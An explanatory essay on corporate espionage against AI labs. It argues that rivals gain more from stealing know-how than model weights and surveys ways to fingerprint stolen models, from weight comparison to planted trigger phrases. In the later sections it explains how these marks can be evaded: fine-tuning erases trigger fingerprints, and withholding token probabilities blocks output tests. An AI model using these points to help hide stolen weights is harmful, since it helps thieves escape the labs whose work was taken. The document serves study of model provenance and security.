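# Why rival firms would target AI know-how rather than stealing model weights

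## What does an AI lab hold that a rival firm could want?

Corporate espionage is the secret taking of one firm's secrets to benefit another. In artificial intelligence (AI), the firms with the most to lose are the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Each finished model is stored as a file of learned numbers, called the *model weights*, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. A lab also has *know-how*, which is what it knows about building and selling models. Much of this is scattered across code, documents and employees' memories.

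Discussions of lab security often start with the weights, since a state, a criminal group or a terrorist could run a stolen model with its safeguards removed. A narrower argument concerns the *legitimate competitor*, meaning a firm that sells openly, has assets and customers within reach of courts, and would suffer if caught stealing. According to this argument, such a firm would gain little from a rival's weights, because the owner would recognise the model in any open deployment and sue. The firm would do better to target the rival's know-how.

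### How a lab makes a model

Engineers start developing a model by gathering text, code, images and other data. They filter out what is useless or repeated and decide how much of each kind to include. RAND, a US research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that labs often scrape this data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. A competitor can usually do the same, but it cannot see how the lab selected and mixed the data.

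Researchers also choose an architecture, which is the structure of the network before any training, and write the code that trains it. In pretraining, the long first phase, the code runs the data through the network in batches, measures how badly the network predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Thousands of processors repeat this for weeks or months. Researchers use know-how to choose the architecture and the settings of the run, and they gain more from small trial runs that show which choices will still work at full scale. Mistakes are expensive. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

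A freshly pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Post-training, a set of cheaper steps, turns it into an assistant or a coding agent. A lab's post-training methods can change what the model can do without a new pretraining run. The lab then copies the finished weights, which take up terabytes, onto servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API) and get the model's output back without ever receiving the weights. Serving a model to millions of people at a tolerable price takes further know-how about speed and memory.

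RAND concentrated on the weights because they contain the result of all this work. To rebuild the model from nothing, an attacker would need the data, the methods and a great deal of *compute*, the processing power used to train or run a model. To run a stolen copy, the attacker would need only a much smaller amount of compute and the architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

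### Four kinds of know-how

A *training recipe* is the set of methods, settings and ordered steps that a lab uses to train a model. One well-known ingredient is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) imagine a thief who had learned RLHF before its inventors published it. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model the thief trained from then on. The valuable part of a recipe can also be very short. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

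*Data practices* are the ways a lab finds, filters, mixes, buys and generates its training data. Amodei gave an example of generating data when he described reasoning models, which work through a hard question at length and then train on their own thoughts. This method reduces the need for outside data. He said OpenAI had it first and Anthropic then developed innovations of its own. Once such a model is on sale, outsiders know that the approach works, but not which questions the lab used or which of the model's attempts it kept.

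A *roadmap* is a lab's unpublished plans for research, products, computing capacity and deals. Part of Anthropic's became public in October 2026, when the company filed the prospectus for its share offering. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI. A competitor that saw such plans early could have arranged its own purchases and research around them. The filing disclosed the total commitment but little of the schedule behind it.

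The remaining kind is the knowledge that people carry. Amodei's career is a lawful example. He and his future cofounders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and built a direct competitor on the conviction that models improve predictably with more compute and data. By his account, they had been among the first to recognise this, and had measured the trend when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. He said OpenAI's leadership broadly accepted the idea, but many people inside and outside the company did not.

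RAND has a narrower term for part of this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define *algorithmic insights* as new techniques, methods and design knowledge that "materially improve" an AI system, whether by making it more efficient, more capable, easier to deploy or better in some comparable way. They sort them by the stage at which they apply:

- *Pretraining and training-time insights* include architectures, training algorithms, discoveries about scaling, and new methods of cleaning or curating data.
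- *Post-training insights* include RLHF and cheap forms of fine-tuning, which adjust a model after its main training.
- *Inference and deployment insights* make a trained model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Examples are quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, and scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it through longer tasks.

The definition of an algorithmic insight excludes compute, raw datasets, model weights, and public general knowledge, unless a lab has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. It covers a new way of filtering web pages but not the filtered pages. It also excludes business plans, because they are not techniques. A competitor might want the pages and the plans as much as the technique, so *know-how* has to be the broader term.

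Weights and know-how also overlap somewhat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations used to produce them.

### Where a rival firm sits among attackers

RAND's 2024 report grades attacks by *operational capacity* (OC), using a scale developed with security experts and reused in the 2026 report. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

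| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | About ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, insiders, industrial espionage organisations |
| OC4 | About 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
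| OC5 | About 1,000, years ahead of public expertise | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND's OC3 category includes both industrial espionage organisations and insiders, such as a senior member of the lab's own research team. An espionage organisation has money and hacking infrastructure but starts with no access, while an insider has few resources but a great deal of access. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping also makes sense for a lab worried about competitors, because a rival can hire or bribe an insider to gain the access its own team lacks.

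The scale measures what an operation can do, not its motive. A large technology company could easily spend more than $1 million, so its place in OC3 is better read as a guess about the operations it would risk than as a limit on its resources. Some rivals also already have access to machines that hold a lab's weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centres while also developing AI themselves. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a senior executive at any of them could order a team to extract the weights from those machines. He also quoted Anthropic's security policy at the time, which listed "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers its weights had to be safe from. At least one lab had therefore included corporate theft of weights in its *threat model*, a defender's account of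 who might attack, what they want and what they can do.

### The argument and its origins

Set out in steps, the argument against that worry runs as follows:

1. A stolen copy of a competitor's model adds little to what a firm can get lawfully.
2. If the firm deployed the copy openly, the owner would recognise it.
3. Recognition would be costly for the firm.
4. Know-how is worth more to the firm than the copy, and its use is harder to prove.
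5. So a legitimate competitor seeks know-how.

Nobody seems to have published these steps as a single argument. They come from writers who mostly had other attackers in mind, and some of the steps apply to rival firms better than others.

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short 2025 blog post by Banerjee, raises the most direct doubts about the commercial value of weights. It lists reasons an attacker might have, but two of them are really reasons not to steal the weights. One is that a thief would not profit from selling access to the model. Banerjee's example is Russia, which lacks the processors and the economies of scale to match OpenAI on price. A large cloud company has both, so the doubt about commercial value applies to it only if it already has a comparable model or can obtain one legally. Banerjee touches on this too, writing that the best weights are worth less at the margin if models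 that anyone may download are only a couple of months behind. The other reason, which applies more easily to a rival firm, is that weights reveal a model's architecture "but not much else" about how the developer made it, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents.

A footnote in the same post describes how a developer could identify a stolen copy of its model. The developer could train the model to give a hidden response only after a secret phrase, then try the phrase on a suspect service. Banerjee is again discussing a state that publishes or sells the model, and the penalty he has in mind is diplomatic. Habryka considered the commercial penalty. He granted that theft by a cloud company would carry "great business and reputation risk" and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, but he still thought an attempt conceivable. An Anthropic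 employee who answered him doubted that executives would approve one, at least until AI became far more capable. Habryka guessed that there was about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

The argument that know-how matters more than weights comes mostly from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called protecting algorithmic secrets "arguably even more important right now" than protecting weights, and wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not help China's government much. He focuses on China throughout and mentions competition between firms mainly through an analogy with quantitative trading, where people had told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to wipe out a firm's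 edge. He also expected that once a model could do AI research by itself, its weights would become more valuable than the know-how.

None of these writers claims that the use of know-how is harder to prove than the use of weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come closest to supporting the idea. They observe that a subtle training trick may leave no sign that an outsider could detect, and that another lab may arrive at the same insight independently. A firm accused of using a stolen trick could therefore say that it had found the trick itself. The point does not apply to insights that are plain to anyone who uses the product, such as the idea of a reasoning model.

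RAND's 2024 report treats the weights as the asset to secure, but it addresses a different problem from commercial rivalry, which is how to stop any attacker, up to the most capable states, from obtaining a model and abusing it without restriction. It also focuses on weights partly because they are easier to protect than an architecture. An architecture is a far smaller piece of information, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can carry it out in memory. These differences also give a thief reasons to prefer know-how.

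The risk that a stolen model would be recognized, and the consequences if it were (premises 2 and 3), deter a firm from selling one. They do much less to deter a firm from running one privately to speed up its own research. The argument that a firm wouldn't steal a model for that purpose depends almost entirely on the claim that the copy would add little. Banerjee made an exception for an unreleased model that accelerates AI research, which he thought well worth stealing. That exception is becoming harder to dismiss as remote, since Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as telling investors that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to build better AI.

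## What would a rival firm gain from a stolen weights file?

The argument's first premise is that a stolen copy of a competitor's model adds little to what a firm can get lawfully. How much it adds depends on what the file contains and on the quality of the models a firm can rent, license or download for free. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a stolen frontier model would put most firms a few months ahead of the best free model, and that they would learn little from it about building its successor.

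### What the file contains and what it lacks

A firm with the weights and enough hardware could run the model without paying the owner or keeping to the owner's usage limits. It could fine-tune the model far more freely than an API allows. It could also read the model's full reasoning, which labs often hide from customers or show only in summary.

A weights file doesn't include the training data or any record of failed experiments, and those experiments may cost far more than the final training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the compute for the final run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, but noted that this excluded earlier research and trial runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The two numbers don't measure the same thing, since the hardware served other projects too, but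 the gap suggests that much of the work lies outside the run that produces the weights. A thief would have to repeat a good deal of that work to build the next model.

Developers who want to share their methods have to publish them separately from the weights. *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*, a newsletter issue, reported that Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super with training datasets and recipes as well as weights. Nvidia would have had little reason to include the datasets and recipes if others could have worked them out from the weights.

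The file also lacks much of the product that customers pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on its tests than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but judges Opus 4.5 more reliable in use. The paper attributes this to Anthropic's work on the scaffolding around the model. A thief with only the weights would have to build its own scaffolding.

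### What weights reveal about how a model was made

A weights file consists of named tables of numbers. The number of tables and their dimensions show how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and whether it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. The precision of the numbers shows how far the lab compressed the model for serving. If the lab had invented a new kind of layer, a competent engineer at the rival firm would probably notice it and could try it in the firm's next model. RAND is referring to this sort of innovation when it warns that access to weights can expose some of a lab's methods.

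The training recipe is much harder to recover, because the weights are only the end point of training. They do not show how large the adjustments were at each stage, the order in which the lab introduced the data, or what it tried and abandoned.

Banerjee's exception for a model trained on its developer's internal documents assumes that a thief could ask the model for the secrets. A commenter on the post doubted that labs train on such material, and thought that prompting might fail to extract it even from a copy taken before post-training. This seems right for models sold to the public, where any customer could ask the same questions, but a model trained for the lab's own researchers would be riskier to lose.

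The same reader thought the weights might also reveal the architecture and some of the training data. The architecture would be easier to work out from a file saved as a complete model object in PyTorch, a common software library, than from a bare list of numbers. Recovering some training data is plausible because language models memorise some passages and can repeat them word for word. But the recovered passages would not show how the lab had filtered its data or in what proportions it had mixed them.

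Banerjee also says that an attacker able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the lab's secrets already. This is more likely to be true of a hacker who has broken into a research network than of a cloud company, since the machines that serve a model to customers need not hold any of the research behind it.

### What a firm can get lawfully

The simplest substitute is to pay for access. In June 2026 the newsletter Latent Space listed OpenAI's price for GPT-5.6 Sol as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, where a token is a short piece of text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. A rival can use a competitor's model from the day it goes on sale. The rival cannot change the weights, and the large labs' terms forbid customers from using the output to build competing models, although some rivals do so anyway. A negotiated licence can also let a firm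 offer the model to its own customers, as the big cloud companies do with Claude.

A firm that wants its own copy of a model can download an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the weights. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 for coding and other long tasks. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) describes a licence that lets firms run, modify, fine-tune and redistribute Ergo without a fee, subject to conditions. Amazon (2026) published results for Ergo, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and closed models of the current and previous generations. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on the first attempt.

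| Model | Weights | Amazon's private software tasks | Amazon's very long tasks | DeepSWE, a public coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed, current | 85.3 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed, current | 80.8 | 44.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed, current | 78.7 | 72.6 | 75.2 |
| Ergo | Open | 65.4 | 20.5 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 58.6 | 13.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous | 55.3 | 7.3 | 69.2 |
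| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous | 40.8 | 5.7 | 60.1 |

The open models match the best closed ones on the public test, but they clearly trail them on the private tasks, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training, and are far behind on very long tasks. Both open models still beat both closed models of the previous generation in every column. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo, but Kimi also beat the older models without that advantage.

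Ergo is also cheap. Amazon puts its average cost at $1.41 per software task, which The Rundown AI reports is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5. The cost per completed task is roughly $2.20 for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5, excluding the cost of checking and repairing failures.

American companies had already turned to Chinese open-weight models for similar reasons. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes a congressional investigation into their use at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the owner of the coding tool Cursor. It found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and effective. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) adds that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and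 hosts. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs on each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the models' developers.

Airbnb and DoorDash do not compete with the frontier labs, so their experience shows only that free models are good enough for a lot of ordinary business. Anysphere is a better comparison because it sells a coding tool in the same market as OpenAI and Anthropic.

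Large competitors may sometimes face stricter terms for these models. Under Ergo's licence, a company needs a separate agreement with Amazon before selling the model as a service if it and its affiliates have taken more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The joint report from the investigation, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China, notes that new Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. Even so, a legitimate competitor would have much less trouble negotiating a licence than stealing the weights.

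### How far the free models trail

The most careful general measurement in 2026 comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the statistical resamplings. When the researchers required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap does not seem to be shrinking steadily.

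Later measurements of particular abilities fall in the same range or slightly above it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5 and six months to pass GPT-5.2.

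The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more aggressively for public ones, and that closed labs do not release all their best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) describes closed models as more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, even though the open model Kimi K3 outscored it on their tests.

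### Serving costs

A firm that has a model's weights still needs expensive hardware to run it. According to Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, Ergo's smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, and the smallest setup in the serving guides is a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips. Such a server sells for $400,000 to $500,000. Gupta cites one test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice Amazon's price for hosted access.

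Much of the difference comes from economies of scale. A chip costs almost as much when it is idle as when it is busy, and a large provider can keep its chips busy with requests from thousands of customers. It can also process many requests together, so the chips read the weights from memory once for each batch. It can spread the wages of the engineers who improve the serving software over far more sales. That software often suits particular chips. The Rundown AI notes that Ergo's advertised peak speeds depend on Amazon's setup, so other companies may not reach them.

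Sellers with the same weights can compete only on how they serve the model. By 3 December, two days after Ergo's release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. The cheapest charged $0.90 per million input tokens and $2.70 per million output tokens, only 10 per cent less than Amazon's $1 and $3.

A stolen frontier model would have fewer competitors. The thief could charge less than the owner because it would not have to recover the research spending from customers. Banerjee expects the owner to respond by releasing its best model and using its scale to win on price. That would probably defeat a small company or a new entrant, but might not defeat a large cloud company.

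### How quickly the lead runs out

Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025, down from 120 days when reasoning models were new and 213 days before those appeared. Amazon's results show how much value an older model loses. Suppose a firm had stolen Opus 4.8 in June 2026, when it was on sale at $5 and $25. By December, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which completed about twice as many of Amazon's private software tasks as Opus 4.8. Ergo, a model that anyone could download, beat Opus 4.8 on 11 of the 12 benchmarks that Amazon published and came within half a point on the other.

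A rival that stole the weights would also need time before it could use the model. The rival would have to write code to load the model, adapt it to different chips, test it and build a product around it, with little help from the people who understood it. Nine providers were serving Ergo within two days, but they had Amazon's guides and no need for secrecy. DoorDash, by contrast, estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

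For example, if a stolen model is six months ahead of the best free alternative at the time of the theft, and the thief takes two months to adapt and serve it, the thief has four months of advantage left. The table shows the remaining advantage for other leads and delays.

| Lead over the best free model | Ready after 1 month | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
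| 4 months | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 months | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 months | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The first three rows are based on leads that researchers measured in 2026 and on a theft on the day of the model's release. A theft two months later would reduce every figure by two months, to a minimum of zero.

The last row is hypothetical, but it matters because the premise depends on other companies continuing to give good models away. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight labs to have funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later. If that happened, or if Beijing restricted access to those models, a stolen model would stay ahead for longer.

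Even four months with a frontier model could be worth a lot of money in a market growing this fast. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, an average of over $4 billion a month. A thief could not expect anything close to that, since Anthropic also had the product and the customers.

### Which rivals would gain most

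Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue more strongly than Banerjee that weights are worth stealing. They write that a frontier model's weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability" with no further spending on research and development. A stolen training recipe helps only someone with the compute, data and engineers to use it. The weights could therefore be worth more than the recipe to a firm with data centres but a weak research team.

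A rival firm might get a better model sooner by stealing one than by building its own. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Amazon assembled the team behind Ergo 11 months before the release. Amazon had its own chips and earlier models to build on, but Ergo still trailed the leading closed models.

Open-weight models limit how much a weak firm would gain from stolen weights. A company whose own models are two years behind can download one that is perhaps six months behind, so the theft would move it forward by six months, not two years. A weak firm would probably also take longer than a strong one to put the stolen model to use.

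A close rival has less to gain. If its own models trail by only a month or two, adapting the stolen one could take that long. It might learn more from the architecture, because it would have the staff to use what they found, and it could still want a model that was ahead in one respect. On Amazon's very long tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 completed 72.6 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 44.9 per cent. OpenAI's engineers can already try Fable on such tasks through paid access. Stealing the weights would let them alter the model and sell it under another name, but Anthropic could then buy access and test it too.

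## Could stolen weights be recognised once they were in use?

The argument's second premise is that the owner of a stolen model would recognise it in any open deployment. That depends mostly on what the owner can examine. Researchers have developed many tests for a *fingerprint*, a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that shows which model it came from. Tests that use the weights are very accurate, even on heavily modified models. But a competitor selling a closed service would expose only the model's output, and tests that use output are much easier to defeat.

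### Comparing two sets of weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two labs that train separately end up with different weights even if they use the same architecture and data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. An examiner can't simply compare two files number by number, because many arrangements of the numbers produce the same model. Good tests therefore measure properties that stay the same across those arrangements.

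Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, take such properties from a model's attention layers, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Each layer contains a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, both large tables of weights. The test has four steps:

1. For each of the first eight layers, the examiner multiplies the two tables in two ways, A = QKᵀ and B = QᵀK, where ᵀ means swapping a table's rows and columns.
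2. From A the examiner takes the 256 largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. From B the examiner takes the 256 largest eigenvalues, which measure the scaling along directions that the matrix preserves. Rearranging Q and K in the ways the researchers considered leaves both lists unchanged.
3. The examiner scales each list to the same overall length and stacks all 16 into a table F of 4,096 numbers, which is the fingerprint.
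4. The examiner adds up the differences between the two models' fingerprints, d = Σ |F₁ − F₂|. A small distance d means that the models are related.

Zhang and colleagues found the threshold by experiment. In their first tests, known derivatives of two base models lay within 21 of their parent, while unrelated models were at least 34 away. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, was only 12.7 away from Llama 2. The researchers then tried thresholds from 22 to 33 on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, and chose 24 because it gave the highest accuracy, 99.6 per cent. That figure may be slightly too high, since they used the same benchmark to choose the threshold and to measure its accuracy, but any threshold from 22 to 26 gave more than 99 per cent.

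The *false-positive rate* is the share of unrelated models that a test wrongly matches. Zhang and colleagues detected 97.9 per cent of the derivatives with the threshold set to allow a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. That rate may be tolerable when a lab has other reasons to suspect one competitor, but a lab that checked 1,000 unrelated models would expect about ten false matches.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, reduce a model to eight numbers. They take one matrix from each layer, measure how evenly it stretches inputs in different directions, and average the results within each of eight bands of depth. Two models match if the squared correlation between their eight numbers is high enough. The test perfectly separated related from unrelated pairs in a set of 29. On a larger set of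 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, it detected 27 of the 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.4 per cent). The larger set is the better guide, and its errors are a reason for some caution about other perfect scores from small tests.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, avoid tuning a threshold on examples. They compare the two models' embeddings, the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. They find the rotation that best lines up one table with the other, and measure how closely it resembles a simple reordering. For unrelated models the rotation should be random, so the probability p of so close a match by chance is roughly at most

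p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

where n is the length of each token's list and c measures the closeness of the match. The factor n! allows for the number of possible orderings, from which the test picks the best. In one experiment the researchers gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion more tokens. With n = 896 and c = 325.9, p came to about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The exact figure depends on an idealised account of randomness, but it leaves no practical room for coincidence.

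With a threshold set in advance, the method classified every pair in LeaFBench correctly. The benchmark's models are small, but the method also gave consistent results on a set that included DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, two of the larger open-weight models. In another experiment, it did not match models trained on the same data from different random starts. That would protect a competitor from a false match if it had bought or scraped much of the same data as its accuser.

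*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) also calculates probabilities and found no false positives between two similar OLMo models that started from different random weights. The test's guarantee holds only when the two models share an architecture and nobody has tried to evade it. The version for altered models worked well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

### Comparing internal activity

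Another group of tests compares the internal values of two models as they process text. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use the way a model refuses harmful requests. They give the model harmful and harmless prompts and record its internal values in each layer. For each layer, they subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction called a refusal vector, then average these vectors over the middle layers. The similarity between two models is 1 if their vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

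Xu and Sheng tested 76 models that other developers had made from six base families by fine-tuning them, quantizing them, adding small modules or merging them with another model. The method picked the right family every time. Choosing among six known families is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model belongs to any of them, so they also proposed rejecting any match that scores below 0.2. Eight independently trained models all scored below 0.1 against one another. The margin is smaller for pruned models, which have had part of their network removed. One pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family.

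Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging. They feed the same ten passages to two models, sort each model's artificial neurons into 64 networks whose members become active together, and look for a network in one model whose activity rises and falls in step with a network in the other. Llama 2 and its chat version scored 0.95 on this measure. The score is the highest of 4,096 pairings, so unrelated models could show some resemblance by chance. Liu and colleagues describe it as an indicator, not a yes-or-no test.

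Both methods require running the suspect model and recording its internal values. A rival's customers can't do that, so an outside accuser couldn't use these tests any more than it could compare the weights.

### Testing a model from outside

A customer of a closed service sees the text it produces and sometimes the probability the model gave each token. The simplest fingerprint to test under these conditions is the one Banerjee proposed, a secret phrase that triggers a hidden response. *KinGuard* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two published schemes of this kind. On untouched copies of three models, the triggers worked at least 90 per cent of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning on public data, neither scheme's triggers worked at all on the two Llama models. On a Qwen model, one scheme's success rate ranged from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent depending on the data, and the other's never exceeded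 10 per cent. A competitor could therefore erase such a fingerprint without knowing it was there.

KinGuard marks a model by planting private knowledge in it. The researchers invented two families with six members in total and trained the model on more than 300 short accounts of them. To check a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of an account and measures how closely its continuation matches the original second half. The test is scored on how well it distinguishes planted accounts from other text, with 50 per cent being chance. Marked models scored 100 per cent before further training and 62 to 100 per cent after it. An unmarked model scored 55 per cent, so a result in the low 60s would prove little.

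Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, look for traces of memorised text in the probabilities. Before releasing the model, the owner trains it on 100 ordinary news passages, and trains a separate reference model on 1,000 similar ones. To test a suspect, the owner makes several variants of each planted passage x by replacing about 30 per cent of its tokens. A model that has memorised x should find it noticeably more probable than the variants x′. With the sign arranged so that a larger number means stronger memorisation, the measure is

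m(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

Some passages are simply more predictable than their variants for any model. The owner corrects for this by subtracting the result for the reference model:

D(x) = m(x) for the suspect − m(x) for the reference

A passage counts as memorised if D(x) reaches a threshold. The owner sets this threshold by calculating D(x) for similar passages that were never in the training data, so that no more than 5 per cent of them reach it. The final score is the percentage of planted passages that reach the threshold, so a model that was not trained on them should score about 5.

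Unmodified copies of the marked models scored 97 to 100. Fine-tuning reduced the scores to between 15 and 98, depending on the model and the data, and pruning one Llama model reduced them to between 13 and 72. Even the low scores suggest copying, because an unrelated model would reach 15 out of 100 only about once in 7,000 attempts if the passages behave independently. But the test needs token probabilities, and a competitor using stolen weights could decline to provide them.

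A lab that planted no identifying marker in its model may still be able to recognise a stolen copy from its own training records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the tendency of models to memorise text seen late in training better than text seen early. If the lab shuffled its data before training, an independent model's output should have no relationship to the order of that data. A clear relationship is strong evidence of copying, with a false-positive rate that the lab can calculate exactly. The lab can run the test without publishing its data. But it may need to collect a lot of text from the suspect service or retrain several models for comparison.

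### Two disputes over open-weight models

In May 2024 a small team of students linked to Stanford released Llama 3-V, a model that handles images and text, and presented it as their own work. Other developers soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The most persuasive test, which Zhang and Goldstein mention as a success for output-based methods, used rare ancient Chinese inscriptions. Llama 3-V could convert them into modern characters, even though the MiniCPM team had labelled images of them for its own training and had not published the data. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes Llama 3-V as an uncredited derivative whose developers withdrew it under public scrutiny. Two of the students apologised.

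The second dispute has not ended so clearly. In mid-2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For four kinds of attention matrix, they calculated the standard deviation, or spread, of the numbers in each layer, then measured how closely Pangu's curve across the layers correlated with Qwen's. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had expanded Qwen into a mixture-of-experts model and trained it further, and they accused the company of fabricating parts of its technical report.

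Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in July 2025. It said it had developed and trained the model independently, not by continuing to train another company's model, and had followed the licences of any open-source code it used.

The method Yoon and colleagues used in their accusation about Pangu has some support. When they tried it on models with known parents, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had made from a smaller Qwen model, the curves stayed similar. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it classified 99.6 per cent of LeaFBench correctly, but with a threshold calibrated on labelled examples. Yoon and colleagues had no calibrated threshold and no measured false-positive rate. They judged Pangu's score against a handful of other models, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored as high as 0.9.

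*Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that the accusers' measure gives high scores even to models of independent origin, which is a more serious problem. One reason may be that each curve has only one point per layer. If the spread of the weights changes smoothly with depth in many models, unrelated curves could correlate well. The evidence against Huawei justifies suspicion, but it is therefore weaker than a correlation of 0.927 suggests. Zhang and Goldstein, writing after the dispute, still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin.

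Both disputes concerned open-weight models, so nobody had to steal MiniCPM or Qwen, and the complaints were about credit and honesty. The disputes show that outsiders can recognise a copied model, or at least argue seriously that they have. In both, the outsiders could examine the suspect model's weights because its developers had published them. A frontier lab might not have that access to a suspected copy.

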